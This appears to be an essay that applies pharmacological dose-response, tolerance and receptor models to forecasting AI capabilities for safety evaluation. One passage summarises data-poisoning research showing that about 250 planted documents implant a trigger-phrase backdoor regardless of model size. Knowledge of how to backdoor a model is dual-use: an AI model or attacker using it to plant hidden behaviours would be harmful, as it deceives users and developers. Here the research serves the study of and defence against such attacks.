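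With 5% MMLU data, most of the 80 models scored close to 0% because they didn't answer in the multiple-choice format. With 10%, the models split into one cluster near 0% and another at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. With more than 20%, all 80 models scored around 25% or higher. The split at 10% also appeared in the loss on MMLU, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster (p < 0.001). At 5%, the loss also showed clusters among the weak models that were not visible in their accuracy.

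By contrast, the models' losses on ordinary training text formed a single smooth cluster. A developer who monitored only that loss could not tell which models had acquired the skill.

This is good evidence that chance can decide whether a model learns something, but the skill was modest. The clusters differed mostly in the ability to give a valid answer, although models above 25% had also recovered some knowledge. With 10% MMLU data, the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B consistently scored around or above the guessing level, but it went through its training data five times and the smaller model only twice, so the extra training rather than its size may explain some of the improvement.

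Zhao and colleagues also trained small models from scratch to turn English statements into questions, using 80 seeds for each setting. The training questions fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler wrong one, and the test showed which rule a model had learned. With three layers, the models clustered around 70% accuracy. With six layers, most reached 100%, but some scored 0%. The larger models applied one rule more consistently, but a minority applied the wrong one. Some runs learned the wrong rule even when all the supporting sentences in the training data favored the correct one. The probability of success may therefore level off below 100%, in which case the ceiling would again have to be estimated.

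In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied models trained on ordinary text without any reinitialization. They used Pythia models, which come with saved copies from throughout training, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one task, the model sees a sequence of numbers, then the start of the same sequence again, and has to predict the next number.

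Some of the smaller models never learned this. All ten models with 160 million parameters learned it, as did all ten with 410 million. When they learned it varied from seed to seed, and larger models learned it earlier on average. In each run, the probability of the correct answer stayed very low and then jumped between one saved copy of the model and the next.

The jump coincided with a change in which earlier tokens the model attended to. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from a checkpoint just after the jump into one just before it, they recovered most of the improvement. The jump therefore reflects a change inside the model and not only a threshold in the scoring.

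Baherwani and colleagues' results match Finney's picture closely if the dose is the number of training steps, though they do not mention toxicology. Each run has its own tolerance, which is the step at which the skill appears. They found that models did not lose the skill afterward, so the share of runs with the skill at a given step is the cumulative distribution of those tolerances.

### How many training runs a test needs

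If a capability appears in a fraction q of training runs, and the runs are independent, the probability that it appears in at least one of n runs is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. When q is 10%, the capability is absent from a single run 90% of the time but appears in at least one of ten runs 65% of the time.

An evaluator usually has to do the reverse and estimate q from the results. If none of n runs has the capability, the highest value of q compatible with this at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For ten such runs, it is 26%.

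| Training runs | Chance of finding a capability that 10% of runs have | Highest true rate still compatible with no successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 95% |
| 3 | 27% | 63% |
| 10 | 65% | 26% |
| 29 | 95% | 9.8% |
| 80 | over 99.9% | 3.7% |

A single negative result therefore provides almost no evidence about what the next training run at the same scale will produce. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of runs acquire a capability, an evaluator would need to test 299 runs and find the capability in none of them. The evaluator would need even more runs if the evaluation sometimes misses the capability when it is there.

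Comparing two scales is also hard. Trevan calculated that if researchers give five animals a dose that kills 25% of the population and five others a dose that kills 75%, the stronger dose will kill no more animals than the weaker one in about 8% of experiments. Five training runs at each of two model sizes would mislead equally often if the true rates at which runs produce the capability were 25% and 75%.

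Runs may not be independent either. Finney warns that insects from a single brood resemble one another, so a batch of them provides less information than the same number of unrelated insects. If the whole batch always responds together, it provides no more information than one insect. Ten training runs that share data and code are a little like a brood. They can show how much the random seed matters for that recipe, but not what would happen if a competitor used better data.

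### Models that developers train only once

Developers can't run this test on frontier models because training even one is so expensive. As a result, nobody observes the population of possible training runs for a frontier model. Cost is also a problem for much smaller models. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) studies training on artificial languages before ordinary text. Its experiments with 3-billion-parameter models used more than a trillion tokens, and it reports only a single run for most settings.

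This objection limits how the probability can be used but doesn't make it meaningless. Once a model exists, it either has the capability or doesn't, so an evaluator should test that model instead of estimating what share of similar runs would have the capability. The probability matters before training, when a developer or regulator has to decide whether a planned amount of compute is safe. They could estimate it by training many small models and extrapolating to larger ones, but such a long extrapolation would have the same weakness as a ceiling estimated from early data.

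The more serious question is whether large models split into clusters at all, since variation may shrink as models grow. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much models trained with different seeds disagreed when predicting the next token. Late in training, larger models came back into agreement faster, and the smallest never did. But agreement was slower and less reliable for rare words, and a specialized dangerous skill may depend more on rare words than on common ones.

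*Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports eight runs at a larger scale, each training a model with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Benchmark accuracy varied greatly, even when every model read the data in the same order and only the initial weights differed, though scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, were fairly stable.

In the 3-billion-parameter study, three runs of the same model had average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. But their scores on a grammar test differed by 1.6 points, and the estimated effect of the artificial language ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) found the same kind of disagreement in models with 154 million parameters and in larger ones, where identical setups sometimes helped in one run and hurt in another. The particular skills that a safety evaluator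 cares about can therefore vary a lot between runs even when the average score is steady.

Fine-tuning can also give variable results in much larger models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three fine-tuning runs that trained a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek and differed only in their seed. The estimated standard deviation in accuracy was 4.4 percentage points, and differences between seeds exceeded the effect of every change to the data or recipe. With only three runs, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7 points. In all three runs, though, the model reasoned entirely in Greek.

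None of these studies shows two clusters in a large model, and most of them could not have found a rare one. If one run in ten belonged to a separate cluster, a study with three runs would miss it 73% of the time, and a study with eight would miss it 43% of the time. Some training is clearly more predictable than this, since repeated reinforcement learning runs by Khatri and colleagues had similar ceilings. Chance clearly affects what models of 1 to 35 billion parameters can do, but it is still unknown whether it makes capabilities all-or-nothing at that scale.

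### Whether runs have stable tolerances

A patient who tolerates a drug today will often tolerate it next month, but it is less clear that a random seed has any lasting trait of this kind. Zhao and colleagues point out that the starting weights produced by one seed have no meaningful relation between models of different sizes. Each point on a curve that follows seed 93 from small models to large ones is therefore a new random draw, unlike one patient's responses to increasing doses.

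Toxicologists similarly disagree about whether the probit curve reflects each individual's fixed tolerance or chance that acts equally on everyone. Suppose a poison kills half of a population, and the survivors recover fully and then receive the same dose again. If tolerances are fixed, almost none of the survivors die the second time. If death is a matter of chance, half of them die, and each further dose kills half of those left.

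Newman and McCloskey (2000), in *The Individual Tolerance Concept Is Not the Sole Explanation*, tested both ideas on fish. They exposed 40 zebra fish to an anesthetic five times and found that the same fish tended to succumb quickly each time. Differences between fish accounted for about three times as much variance as unexplained variation did. They also exposed mosquitofish to lethal concentrations of salt or pentachlorophenol, a pesticide, and later exposed the survivors again. The survivors died about as fast as fish that had previously received only a harmless concentration, as the chance explanation predicts.

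The dispute has continued. Sowa, Bednarska and Laskowski (2024), in *Mortality Pattern of Poecilus cupreus Beetles after Repeated Topical Exposure to Insecticide*, found signs of fixed tolerances in beetles from unsprayed meadows and a more random pattern of deaths in beetles from sprayed fields. They argue that deaths look random when a population has little genetic variation, because its members have nearly equal tolerances.

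Researchers could adapt the fish experiment to AI models by reusing each set of starting numbers with several orderings of the training data. If the same starting numbers kept succeeding, they would be a stable trait. They probably explain only part of why some runs succeed, since Dodge and colleagues (2020), whom Zhao and colleagues cite, concluded that starting numbers and data order contribute equally to variation in performance.

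For a developer who trains a series of models at the same scale, it is safer to assume that chance determines which runs produce a dangerous capability. Each run uses new random initial weights and a new data order, so if 10% of runs produce the capability, the next run has a 10% chance of producing it even if all the earlier models lacked it.

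## The case that the comparison fails because capabilities have no fixed receptor

A curve can predict test scores accurately without explaining why they level off. Many drugs' effects level off because the drug has occupied all the available receptors. Training has no obvious equivalent to a fixed supply of receptors, because it changes the network it acts on. A capability could therefore follow a drug-like curve at every amount of training tested so far and then depart from it at the next.

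### Where the binding curve comes from

Suppose a tissue has T receptors, and B of them have a drug molecule attached. The law of mass action is the rule that a reaction's speed is proportional to the concentrations of the substances taking part. At drug concentration C, free receptors therefore pick up drug at a rate k₁ · C · (T − B), and occupied receptors lose it at a rate k₂ · B. At equilibrium, the two rates are equal:

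k₁ · C · (T − B) = k₂ · B

Solving for B gives

B = T · C / (Kd + C), with Kd = k₂/k₁

The drug occupies half of the receptors when its concentration, C, equals the dissociation constant, Kd. It occupies 91% at ten times that concentration and 99% at a hundred times. The number of occupied receptors can't exceed the total number of receptors, T, however much drug is added.

Raffa (2026), in *Two Routes to the Same Equation*, derives the same formula without reaction rates by treating a receptor as a site that is either empty or holds one molecule. The same reasoning describes gas molecules sticking to a surface and electrons filling an energy level. Raffa argues that these cases resemble each other because each involves a small number of sites that exchange particles with a large reservoir. If so, the formula's ceiling can be trusted because the number of sites is finite.

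Kenakin (2015), in *The mass action equation in pharmacology*, lists four assumptions behind the formula. Training seems to violate all of them.

| Assumption about a drug | What happens in training |
|---|---|
| Every receptor is equally accessible | Examples differ in which parts of the network they change |
| The drug can come loose again | The changed weights stay after the training data are gone |
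| A receptor is either free or bound, with one affinity | Weights change by degrees, with no obvious unit that is free or bound |
| Binding changes neither the drug nor the receptor | Each update changes the network that the next example acts on |

Receptor theory also assumes that the system has reached equilibrium. *Yeast GPCR signaling reflects the fraction of occupied receptors, not the number* points out that the standard theory leaves out time. A cell that responds before binding reaches equilibrium can distinguish between drug concentrations that would both nearly fill its receptors at equilibrium. A training run has no such equilibrium, and it often stops because the money or data runs out.

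The last assumption in the table matters most, and real receptors violate it too. Binding can change a receptor's shape, which affects how tightly the receptor holds the drug. The asthma drug salbutamol binds its receptor five times less tightly when the receptor cannot couple to a signaling protein inside the cell. Some drugs also make cells pull receptors in from their surface. Kenakin notes that the curve can keep its familiar shape in such systems, although its midpoint no longer measures binding strength alone.

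A dose-response curve can therefore still apply when the target changes. But a drug that changes a receptor's shape mostly shifts it between forms it could already take, while enough training can build structures that the original network lacked. When it does, the maximum response rises with the amount of training.

Suppose a model's existing abilities let it solve at most 40% of a set of tasks, and fine-tuning brings out these abilities with a midpoint of 10 units of data. The same fine-tuning also slowly teaches new abilities, which raise the ceiling toward 100% with a midpoint of 10,000 units.

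| Units of data | Tasks solved, fixed ceiling | Tasks solved, rising ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 20% |
| 100 | 36% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 40% | 45% |
| 10,000 | 40% | 70% |
| 100,000 | 40% | 95% |

An evaluator who stopped at 100 units would estimate a ceiling of about 40%. More precise measurements at those doses would help little, because that estimate is correct for the abilities the model started with. The baseline and midpoint can also change, since a model that has learned one skill may start out better at a related one and need less data to master it.

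### Separating the drug from the tissue

Clark, who studied the action of acetylcholine on frog muscle in the 1920s, proposed that a drug's effect is proportional to the number of receptors it occupies. Pharmacologists themselves found this inadequate, and Raffa describes two kinds of exception. Some drugs, called partial agonists, produce less than the maximum response even when they occupy every receptor. In other cases, a drug produces nearly the maximum response while many receptors are still empty.

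In 1956, Stephenson separated binding from effect. A drug produces a stimulus equal to its efficacy ε times the share of receptors it occupies, and the response is some unknown function f of that stimulus:

response = f(ε · C/(Kd + C))

Colquhoun (2005) explains that ε is small for partial agonists, very large for full agonists, and zero for drugs that bind without activating the receptor. Stephenson's scheme also accounts for spare receptors. For instance, the voltage change where a nerve meets a muscle reaches its maximum when only a small share of the channels are open.

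The two properties are much harder to measure separately than Stephenson thought. Higham and Colquhoun (2024) explain in *The affinity–efficacy problem* that Stephenson assumed a binding experiment measures only how tightly a drug binds. But an agonist changes the receptor's shape, which in turn affects binding, so a more effective drug also appears to bind more tightly. In the simplest model, the drug occupies half of the receptors at a concentration of Kd/(1 + g), where g is the ratio of active to inactive receptors among the occupied ones.

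With a Kd of 100 nanomolar, the concentration that produces half the maximum response is 50 nanomolar when the efficacy g is 1 and 0.1 nanomolar when g is 1,000, a 500-fold difference due entirely to efficacy. Measuring the maximum response often doesn't separate affinity from efficacy either, because 95% of receptors become active when g is 20 and 99.9% when g is 1,000, a difference that most experiments would miss.

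This should worry anyone who hopes to infer a mechanism from an AI curve, because pharmacologists had a theory of receptors and decades of careful experiments and still didn't identify the mistake until 1987.

Black and Leff separated the drug's contribution from the tissue's in *Operational Models of Pharmacological Agonism* (1983). They began with the observation that response curves are commonly hyperbolas, which are Hill curves with a coefficient of 1. If binding also follows a hyperbola, they reasoned, the step from binding to response must follow one too:

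E = Em · B / (KE + B)

Em is the largest response the tissue can give, and KE is the number of occupied receptors that produces half of it. Substituting the binding formula for B gives the operational model:

E = Em · τC / (Kd + (1 + τ)C), with τ = T/KE

The transducer ratio τ is high when a tissue has many receptors or responds strongly with only a few of them occupied. The observed ceiling is Em · τ/(1 + τ) and the midpoint is Kd/(1 + τ), so both depend on the tissue as well as the drug.

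Researchers can test the model's prediction by permanently disabling some of the receptors. For a drug with a τ of 10 in the intact tissue, the model predicts the following.

| Receptors left | τ | Ceiling, as a share of Em | Midpoint, relative to intact tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 91% | 1 |
| 50% | 5 | 83% | 1.8 |
| 10% | 1 | 50% | 5.5 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 9% | 10 |

Such experiments are also needed to estimate the model's parameters. *A critical re-evaluation of the slope factor of the operational model* (Randáková, Nelic and Jakubík, 2023) explains that Em, Kd and τ depend on one another, so a single response curve cannot determine all three. Researchers therefore compare curves from tissue with and without disabled receptors, or from cells with different numbers of receptors.

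In return, they can predict a drug's effect in a tissue where they have not tested it. Researchers often test drugs in tissues other than the ones the drugs are meant for, according to a textbook from Open Education Alberta. Suppose an established drug has a τ of 0.4 in the test cells and a new one has a τ of 0.3. They produce 29% and 23% of the maximum response, so both look weak. If τ is a hundred times higher in the patient's tissue, they produce 98% and 97%, so the new drug works almost as well as the established one.

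### What would play each part in a model

The operational model could describe fine-tuning if each of its terms had a counterpart in an AI model. The counterparts proposed below do not come from Black and Leff or from the AI researchers discussed so far.

| Term | In a tissue | Closest counterpart in an AI model | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Concentration of the drug | Amount of fine-tuning data | The effect depends on what the data contain |
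| Kd | Concentration that occupies half of the receptors | Amount of data that engages half of the structures behind a skill | Nobody can count engaged structures separately from the score |
| T | Number of receptors | Amount of relevant structure in the model | Training can add more |
| KE | Occupied receptors that give half of the largest response | Engaged structure that gives half of the best score | It changes with the difficulty of the test |
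| Em | Largest response the tissue can give | Best score the model can reach | It can rise as the model learns |

The biggest problem is T. A researcher could disable parts of a network and see whether the ceiling and midpoint move together as they do in the receptor experiment. But the researcher would first need to know what fraction of the relevant structure those parts make up, and to know that fine-tuning doesn't replace them.

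### Elicitation and teaching

Whether anything could correspond to T depends on whether fine-tuning elicits an ability or teaches it. The structure behind an elicited ability exists before fine-tuning, while the dose has to build that structure if the ability is taught. Models can start from the same score in both cases, so Donoway and colleagues distinguish them by how much information the model absorbs from the data.

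Their measure, excess description length (EDL), comes from an imagined exchange between Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model and the same training procedure. Alice has a list of questions and answers, but Bob has only the questions. Alice sends the answers one at a time, using the model's predictions to compress them. If the model gives the correct answer a probability p, sending it takes log₂(1/p) bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of one half and 3 bits for one eighth. After each answer, both train their copies on it, so the copies remain identical and later answers usually take fewer bits. Bob ends up with the same trained model as Alice without her sending any weights.

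The total number of bits includes some unpredictability that remains even after training. To remove it, Donoway and colleagues subtract what the same number of new answers would cost with the final model:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n · L

Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss on answer i before it trains on that answer, and L is its average loss on new answers after training.

Suppose two models both start at 5 bits per answer and end at 1 bit after 1,000 examples. The first drops to 1 bit after a single example, so its answers take 1,004 bits in total to encode and its EDL is 4 bits. The second improves at a constant rate, so its answers take about 3,000 bits and its EDL is about 2,000 bits. Comparing only the starting and final losses would show no difference between the models, but the second absorbed 500 times as much information.

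A toy model in the paper shows how a few bits can unlock a whole skill. A learner chooses between several rules, and the first example eliminates all but one. If there are eight equally likely rules and each predicts a different answer, encoding the first answer takes 3 bits and encoding the later ones takes none. The EDL is therefore 3 bits whether there are ten examples or ten thousand. A pretrained model may be in a similar position when a question is ambiguous. "What is 2 + 2?" could call for "4" or for "A simple addition problem", and one example may settle which.

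In another toy model, which resembles teaching, the learner has to see at least one example of every concept in a set before it can do the task reliably. With 100 equally common concepts, this takes about 520 random examples on average, including about 100 to find the last missing concept.

Experiments with models of 1 to 14 billion parameters showed the same two patterns. As the dataset grew, the information absorbed per token fell steadily in elicitation but rose at first in teaching. When the researchers shuffled the answers, EDL dropped to nearly zero, which suggests it measures learnable structure and not just the amount of training.

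*Bits That Count*, the companion paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, reports that when a model already has an ability, a few bits in a single example can often unlock a large fraction of its maximum performance. Teaching a model an ability it lacks takes orders of magnitude more information to reach comparable performance. The experiments covered arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning.

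These results suggest that, at most, elicitation has something like a fixed target. The relevant structure exists before the dose, and a dose of a few bits probably leaves most of it unchanged. If so, the ceiling on the response reflects what the model could already do. In teaching, training produces the receptors, so they can't be counted beforehand.

Donoway and colleagues report that teaching a model a skill in advance, such as multiplication written with operators, changed a later task from teaching into elicitation. This reduced the information the task required by a factor of about 10 to 100, or a dose ratio of 0.01 to 0.1. An evaluator who measured the threshold before the first round of training would have overestimated the later threshold by the same factor.

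Some fine-tuning does have a fixed capacity. LoRA, a common method, trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original weights unchanged. It falls behind full fine-tuning once the model has to absorb more than about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable parameter in elicitation, or about 1 bit or more in teaching. Although this resembles a drug running out of receptors, the limit comes from the training method, and a developer can raise it by training more parameters. Donoway and colleagues say these thresholds are empirical and their theoretical basis is unknown.

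An evaluator could use EDL to help decide how much to trust a ceiling. If the information absorbed per example falls from the start, a plateau may reflect a real limit on what the model already knows. If it rises, a plateau is weaker evidence about larger doses. This check can mislead because models quickly learn the answer format, which can make the early part of a teaching curve resemble elicitation. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer to reduce this problem. Their analysis covers only supervised fine-tuning and would need further work before it applied to reinforcement learning. They leave open whether EDL can predict the ceiling of a capability.

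### Interventions on a finished model

The receptor comparison works better when researchers don't change the model's weights. In mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behavior, researchers often disable a part and measure what changes, a method called ablation. Mechanistic Validity, an online framework for evaluating such research, uses pharmacology as one of its five foundations. The site names no author, and its taxonomy page was last updated on 16 May 2026.

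The dose in this framework is the strength of an intervention, such as how strongly researchers ablate a component. Mechanistic Validity recommends testing at least five strengths and reporting a Hill curve. It also applies Stephenson's distinction between a drug's binding and its effect, since a component can be highly active during a task without causing the behavior. The comparison with Black and Leff concerns backup mechanisms. Ablating an important attention head may change little if other parts of the network can take over, and a single ablation cannot separate the head's contribution from this compensation.

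Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, make a similar argument from neuroscience. Briefly silencing one brain region in a zebra finch disrupts its singing at once, but permanent damage to the region causes only temporary problems. In language models, later components partly compensate for ablated attention heads, by an amount that varies between inputs.

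Mechanistic Validity also describes where its own comparison fails. The body can break down a drug or keep it out of the brain, whereas an ablation reaches its target immediately and completely. But an ablation is hard to limit to its target, because ablating an attention head removes everything the head does. Evidence in the field often falls short of the pharmacological criteria. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* rates a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 Small as "Weak" on these criteria, although it calls the circuit the most thoroughly analyzed in the field.

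Researchers have derived an S-curve for activation steering without assuming a receptor. Pinto cites a proof by Taimeskhanov and colleagues that, in a simplified model, the effect of steering follows a hyperbolic tangent, and that the context changes the scale on which steering strength acts. This curve is S-shaped when plotted against steering strength, while a Hill curve is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of the dose.

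These interventions don't change the weights, so the researcher can identify a target that exists both before and after the dose. Training does change the weights, so a target present before it may not persist. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that the algorithms a network uses can stay fairly consistent across training and model sizes while the components that carry them out change. If training has a stable target, it may be an algorithm, and nobody knows how to count algorithms the way pharmacologists count receptors.

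### Curves without a known receptor

Defenders of the comparison can reply that pharmacologists worked for decades without having identified their receptors. Hill wanted to find out "whether an equation of this type can satisfy all the observations" (quoted by Kenakin), and did not give the equation's constant a direct physical meaning. Maehle's *The Quantification and Differentiation of the Drug Receptor Theory, c. 1910-1960* (2005) notes that receptors "were still hypothetical entities" in the early 1960s, when quantitative work based on them was already central to molecular pharmacology. Finney's probit analysis requires no receptor, only individuals with different tolerances.

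This argument is a good defense of the curves as descriptions, since the fits by Khatri and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues summarize their data well whether or not a model contains anything like a receptor. But it doesn't justify relying on the curves' ceilings. Even from a hypothetical receptor, researchers could derive testable predictions, such as how the ceiling and midpoint should move when they disable some of the receptors. The AI curves provide no comparable basis for predicting what happens when someone changes the model.

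Pharmacology also shows the risk of adding a term only because it improves the fit. Black and colleagues added an exponent n to the operational model to describe steeper and flatter curves. Randáková and colleagues point out that n has no mechanistic basis and distorts the other parameters. When n goes from 1 to 2, the ceiling rises from 91% to 99% of Em for a drug with a τ of 10, but falls from 9% to 1% for a drug with a τ of 0.1. In some experiments, the fitted model put drugs in the wrong order of efficacy. Randáková and colleagues generally prefer a version in which steepness affects neither the ceiling nor the midpoint.

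Without a mechanism, the only reason to extrapolate an AI curve is that similar extrapolations have worked before. That is a good reason for a forecast as short as those of Khatri and colleagues, but it gives little support for extrapolating to a hundred times as much compute or to a skill such as cyberattack.

A pharmacologist who knows that a drug already occupies 99% of its receptors can be confident that a hundredfold higher dose will add very little through those receptors, even if nobody has ever given that dose. When a model's score flattens, an evaluator cannot draw the same conclusion, because a hundred times as much training might teach the model something new. If the model would have to learn the capability of concern, the evaluator needs results from training runs close to the size in question.

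## Whether compute is absorbed and cleared as a drug is

Pharmacologists can predict how much of a drug will remain in a patient's blood tomorrow from only the dose, the volume the drug spreads through and the clearance, without knowing which receptor it acts on. Similar calculations would help AI evaluators estimate how much compute a capability will need next year, or how much of a trained behavior will survive later fine-tuning, even if nobody ever finds an AI counterpart to the receptor.

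### Choosing a unit for the dose

A given dose of a drug is less concentrated, and so less effective, in a larger volume. Similarly, a fixed number of training examples might have less effect in a larger dataset.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this with data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in a model's training data to give it a hidden behavior. In their main experiment, the behavior was to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, the "Chinchilla-optimal" amount, and the two smaller sizes also on half and twice that amount. They used three random seeds per setting, for a total of 72 models.

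At every model size, 250 documents were enough to implant the behavior and 100 were not. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so if the effect depended on concentration, they should have needed about 20 times as many documents. The table compares the smallest and largest models at 250 documents, with training compute calculated from the common estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

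| Measure of the dose | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters | Larger model's dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of poisoned documents | 250 | 250 | The same |
| Share of training tokens | 0.0035% | 0.00016% | 22 times lower |
| Compute spent on those documents | 1.5 × 10^15 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^16 FLOP | 22 times higher |
| Compute for the whole run | 4.3 × 10^19 FLOP | 2.0 × 10^22 FLOP | 470 times higher |

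The two models responded similarly, so their sensitivity is the same only if the dose is measured as the number of documents. The larger model would appear 22 times more sensitive if the dose were measured as a share of the data, and 22 times less sensitive if it were measured as compute spent on the documents.

More clean text might dilute the poison while larger models learn from fewer examples, so the two effects could have canceled out. The runs with half and twice the usual text partly rule this out, because they changed the amount of clean text without changing the model. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B gave similar results, as raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples were needed.

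Even a count of examples is an imperfect unit of dose. In a separate experiment, a 6.9-billion-parameter model needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell into the same training update. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model has to be trained on the behavior in a certain number of successive updates. They tested only simple behaviors and leave open whether more complex ones need more data.

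Clean text does dilute some effects. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, planted benchmark questions in training data and measured how much better models did on them than on similar questions they had never seen. A model with 124 million parameters that saw each question 12 times had an advantage of 18 percentage points when it trained on twice the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text. With the same model and number of repetitions, the advantage was too small to detect at 15 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount, so concentration did matter here.

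A theoretical paper, *Learning Under Forgetting* (2026), suggests how both results could be right. In its model, a pattern gains strength η whenever it appears in the training data and loses a fraction d of its strength at every step. If the pattern appears in a share p of the steps, its average strength settles where gains balance losses:

strength = (1 − d) · η · p / d

This closely resembles the formula for a drug given by continuous drip, whose concentration settles at the infusion rate divided by the clearance. Early in training, when the model has had little time to forget, the strength depends mainly on how many times the pattern has appeared, but once the strength has settled, it depends on the share p.

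Suppose a developer spreads 250 documents evenly over a training run, and a pattern lasts 1/d steps on average. The pattern's final strength is 95% of what it would be without forgetting if the run is a tenth as long as that, 63% if it is equally long, and 10% if it is ten times as long. Souly and colleagues trained on at most twice the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text, while the longest runs by Bordt and colleagues used 15 times the optimal amount. This difference in training length could explain the disagreement, but the studies also implanted different things, and neither tested the explanation.

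### How much of the dose the model absorbs

Only part of a swallowed drug reaches the blood. Training data can also be partly wasted, most obviously when a model is trained on the same text again. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (Bethune, Grangier and colleagues, 2025) cites a formula by Muennighoff and colleagues in which the value of repeated text levels off as 1 − e^(−R/R*), where R is the number of repetitions and R* is a fitted constant. Two runs with equal compute can therefore have different effective doses if one uses more fresh text.

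Because patients absorb drugs differently, doctors sometimes measure the concentration in the blood instead of relying on the dose. Pretraining loss could serve a similar purpose, since it reflects what a model got out of its compute and data. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the trend in this loss for the company's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He was responding to Jakub Pachocki, who had published OpenAI's trend and proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Neither of them relies on the comparison with blood levels.

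Kaplan writes that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But pretraining loss doesn't reflect later reinforcement learning, which teaches models skills such as writing code and solving science problems. Two models with the same pretraining loss could therefore differ greatly in a dangerous skill. A complete measure of exposure would have to include what reinforcement learning adds, and no single number does that yet.

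### Algorithmic progress as a change in potency

Better training methods make compute more potent, because a model then needs less of it to reach the same capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the size of this effect from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They combined the scores into one capability number C for each model and related it to training compute F:

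C = k · ln F + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the training methods, including the data. If b rises by Δb, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). Ho and colleagues estimated k at 0.168 from three families of Llama models and found that b rose by 0.297 per year among leading models. The compute needed therefore falls about sixfold a year, which is a dose ratio of about 0.17.

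At that rate, a capability that requires 10^26 FLOP today would require about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. The estimate is very uncertain, mostly because k differed across the three families. The table shows the consequences for this capability.

| Fall in compute needed per year | Basis | Cost in one year (FLOP) | Cost in two years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Low end of the range | 10^26 | 10^26 |
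| 4-fold | Llama 2 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| 6-fold | Central estimate | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 20-fold | Llama 3.1 | 5 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^23 |
| 50-fold | High end of the range | 2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^22 |

The equation also assumes that progress helps equally at every scale. On a plot of capability against the logarithm of compute, the line shifts left without changing its slope, as a Hill curve does when only its midpoint falls. Ho and colleagues note that the true rate could differ between 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP, but they had too little data to check.

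*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a new model design cuts the compute needed by a factor of only 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP but by a factor of 4 at 10^25, so the gain in potency would depend on the dose. If many real improvements are like this, the two-year figure of 2.8 × 10^24 is too low, because it applies gains measured in large runs to a run 36 times smaller than today's.

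Some of the apparent gain may also come from a different dose, the compute used at inference. Many of the recent models in the data reason at length before answering, and the equation counts only training compute. An evaluator who gave such a model a small token budget would probably see less of the improvement.

Anthropic's figures are consistent with a large gain in potency. Kaplan reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used under 10^26 FLOP. That figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum post about the announcement. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that the largest Claude models could have used more. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, attributes much of the recent improvement to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*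 (2026), a Chinese news report.

A threshold dose in FLOP therefore holds only for a particular date, which is awkward for laws that set a fixed threshold. A drug's threshold dose stays the same because its molecules don't improve from year to year.

### Forgetting and the constant half-life

The body removes a drug on its own within hours or days. A model's weights stay the same until someone changes them, so a saved copy of a dangerous model will be just as dangerous in ten years. Any counterpart to clearance has to be a loss of capability per step or token of further training.

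Bordt and colleagues describe a mechanism that would give a neural network the constant half-life of the one-compartment model. Developers commonly use weight decay, a setting that shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step. If the learning rate is γ and the weight decay is λ, that fraction is γλ. After t steps, the direct contribution of an earlier update has shrunk to

(1 − γλ)^t ≈ e^(−γλt)

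Weight decay acts as exponential elimination with k = γλ, where γ is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay coefficient. For a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, the half-life is about 23,000 steps. Developers usually lower the learning rate during training, which would lengthen the half-life toward the end.

Bordt and colleagues then compared this formula with actual forgetting at four levels of weight decay. More weight decay caused faster forgetting, but at every level the model lost its advantage on the planted questions sooner than the formula predicts. Models also forgot without any weight decay, so later updates must interfere with what the model learned from earlier ones.

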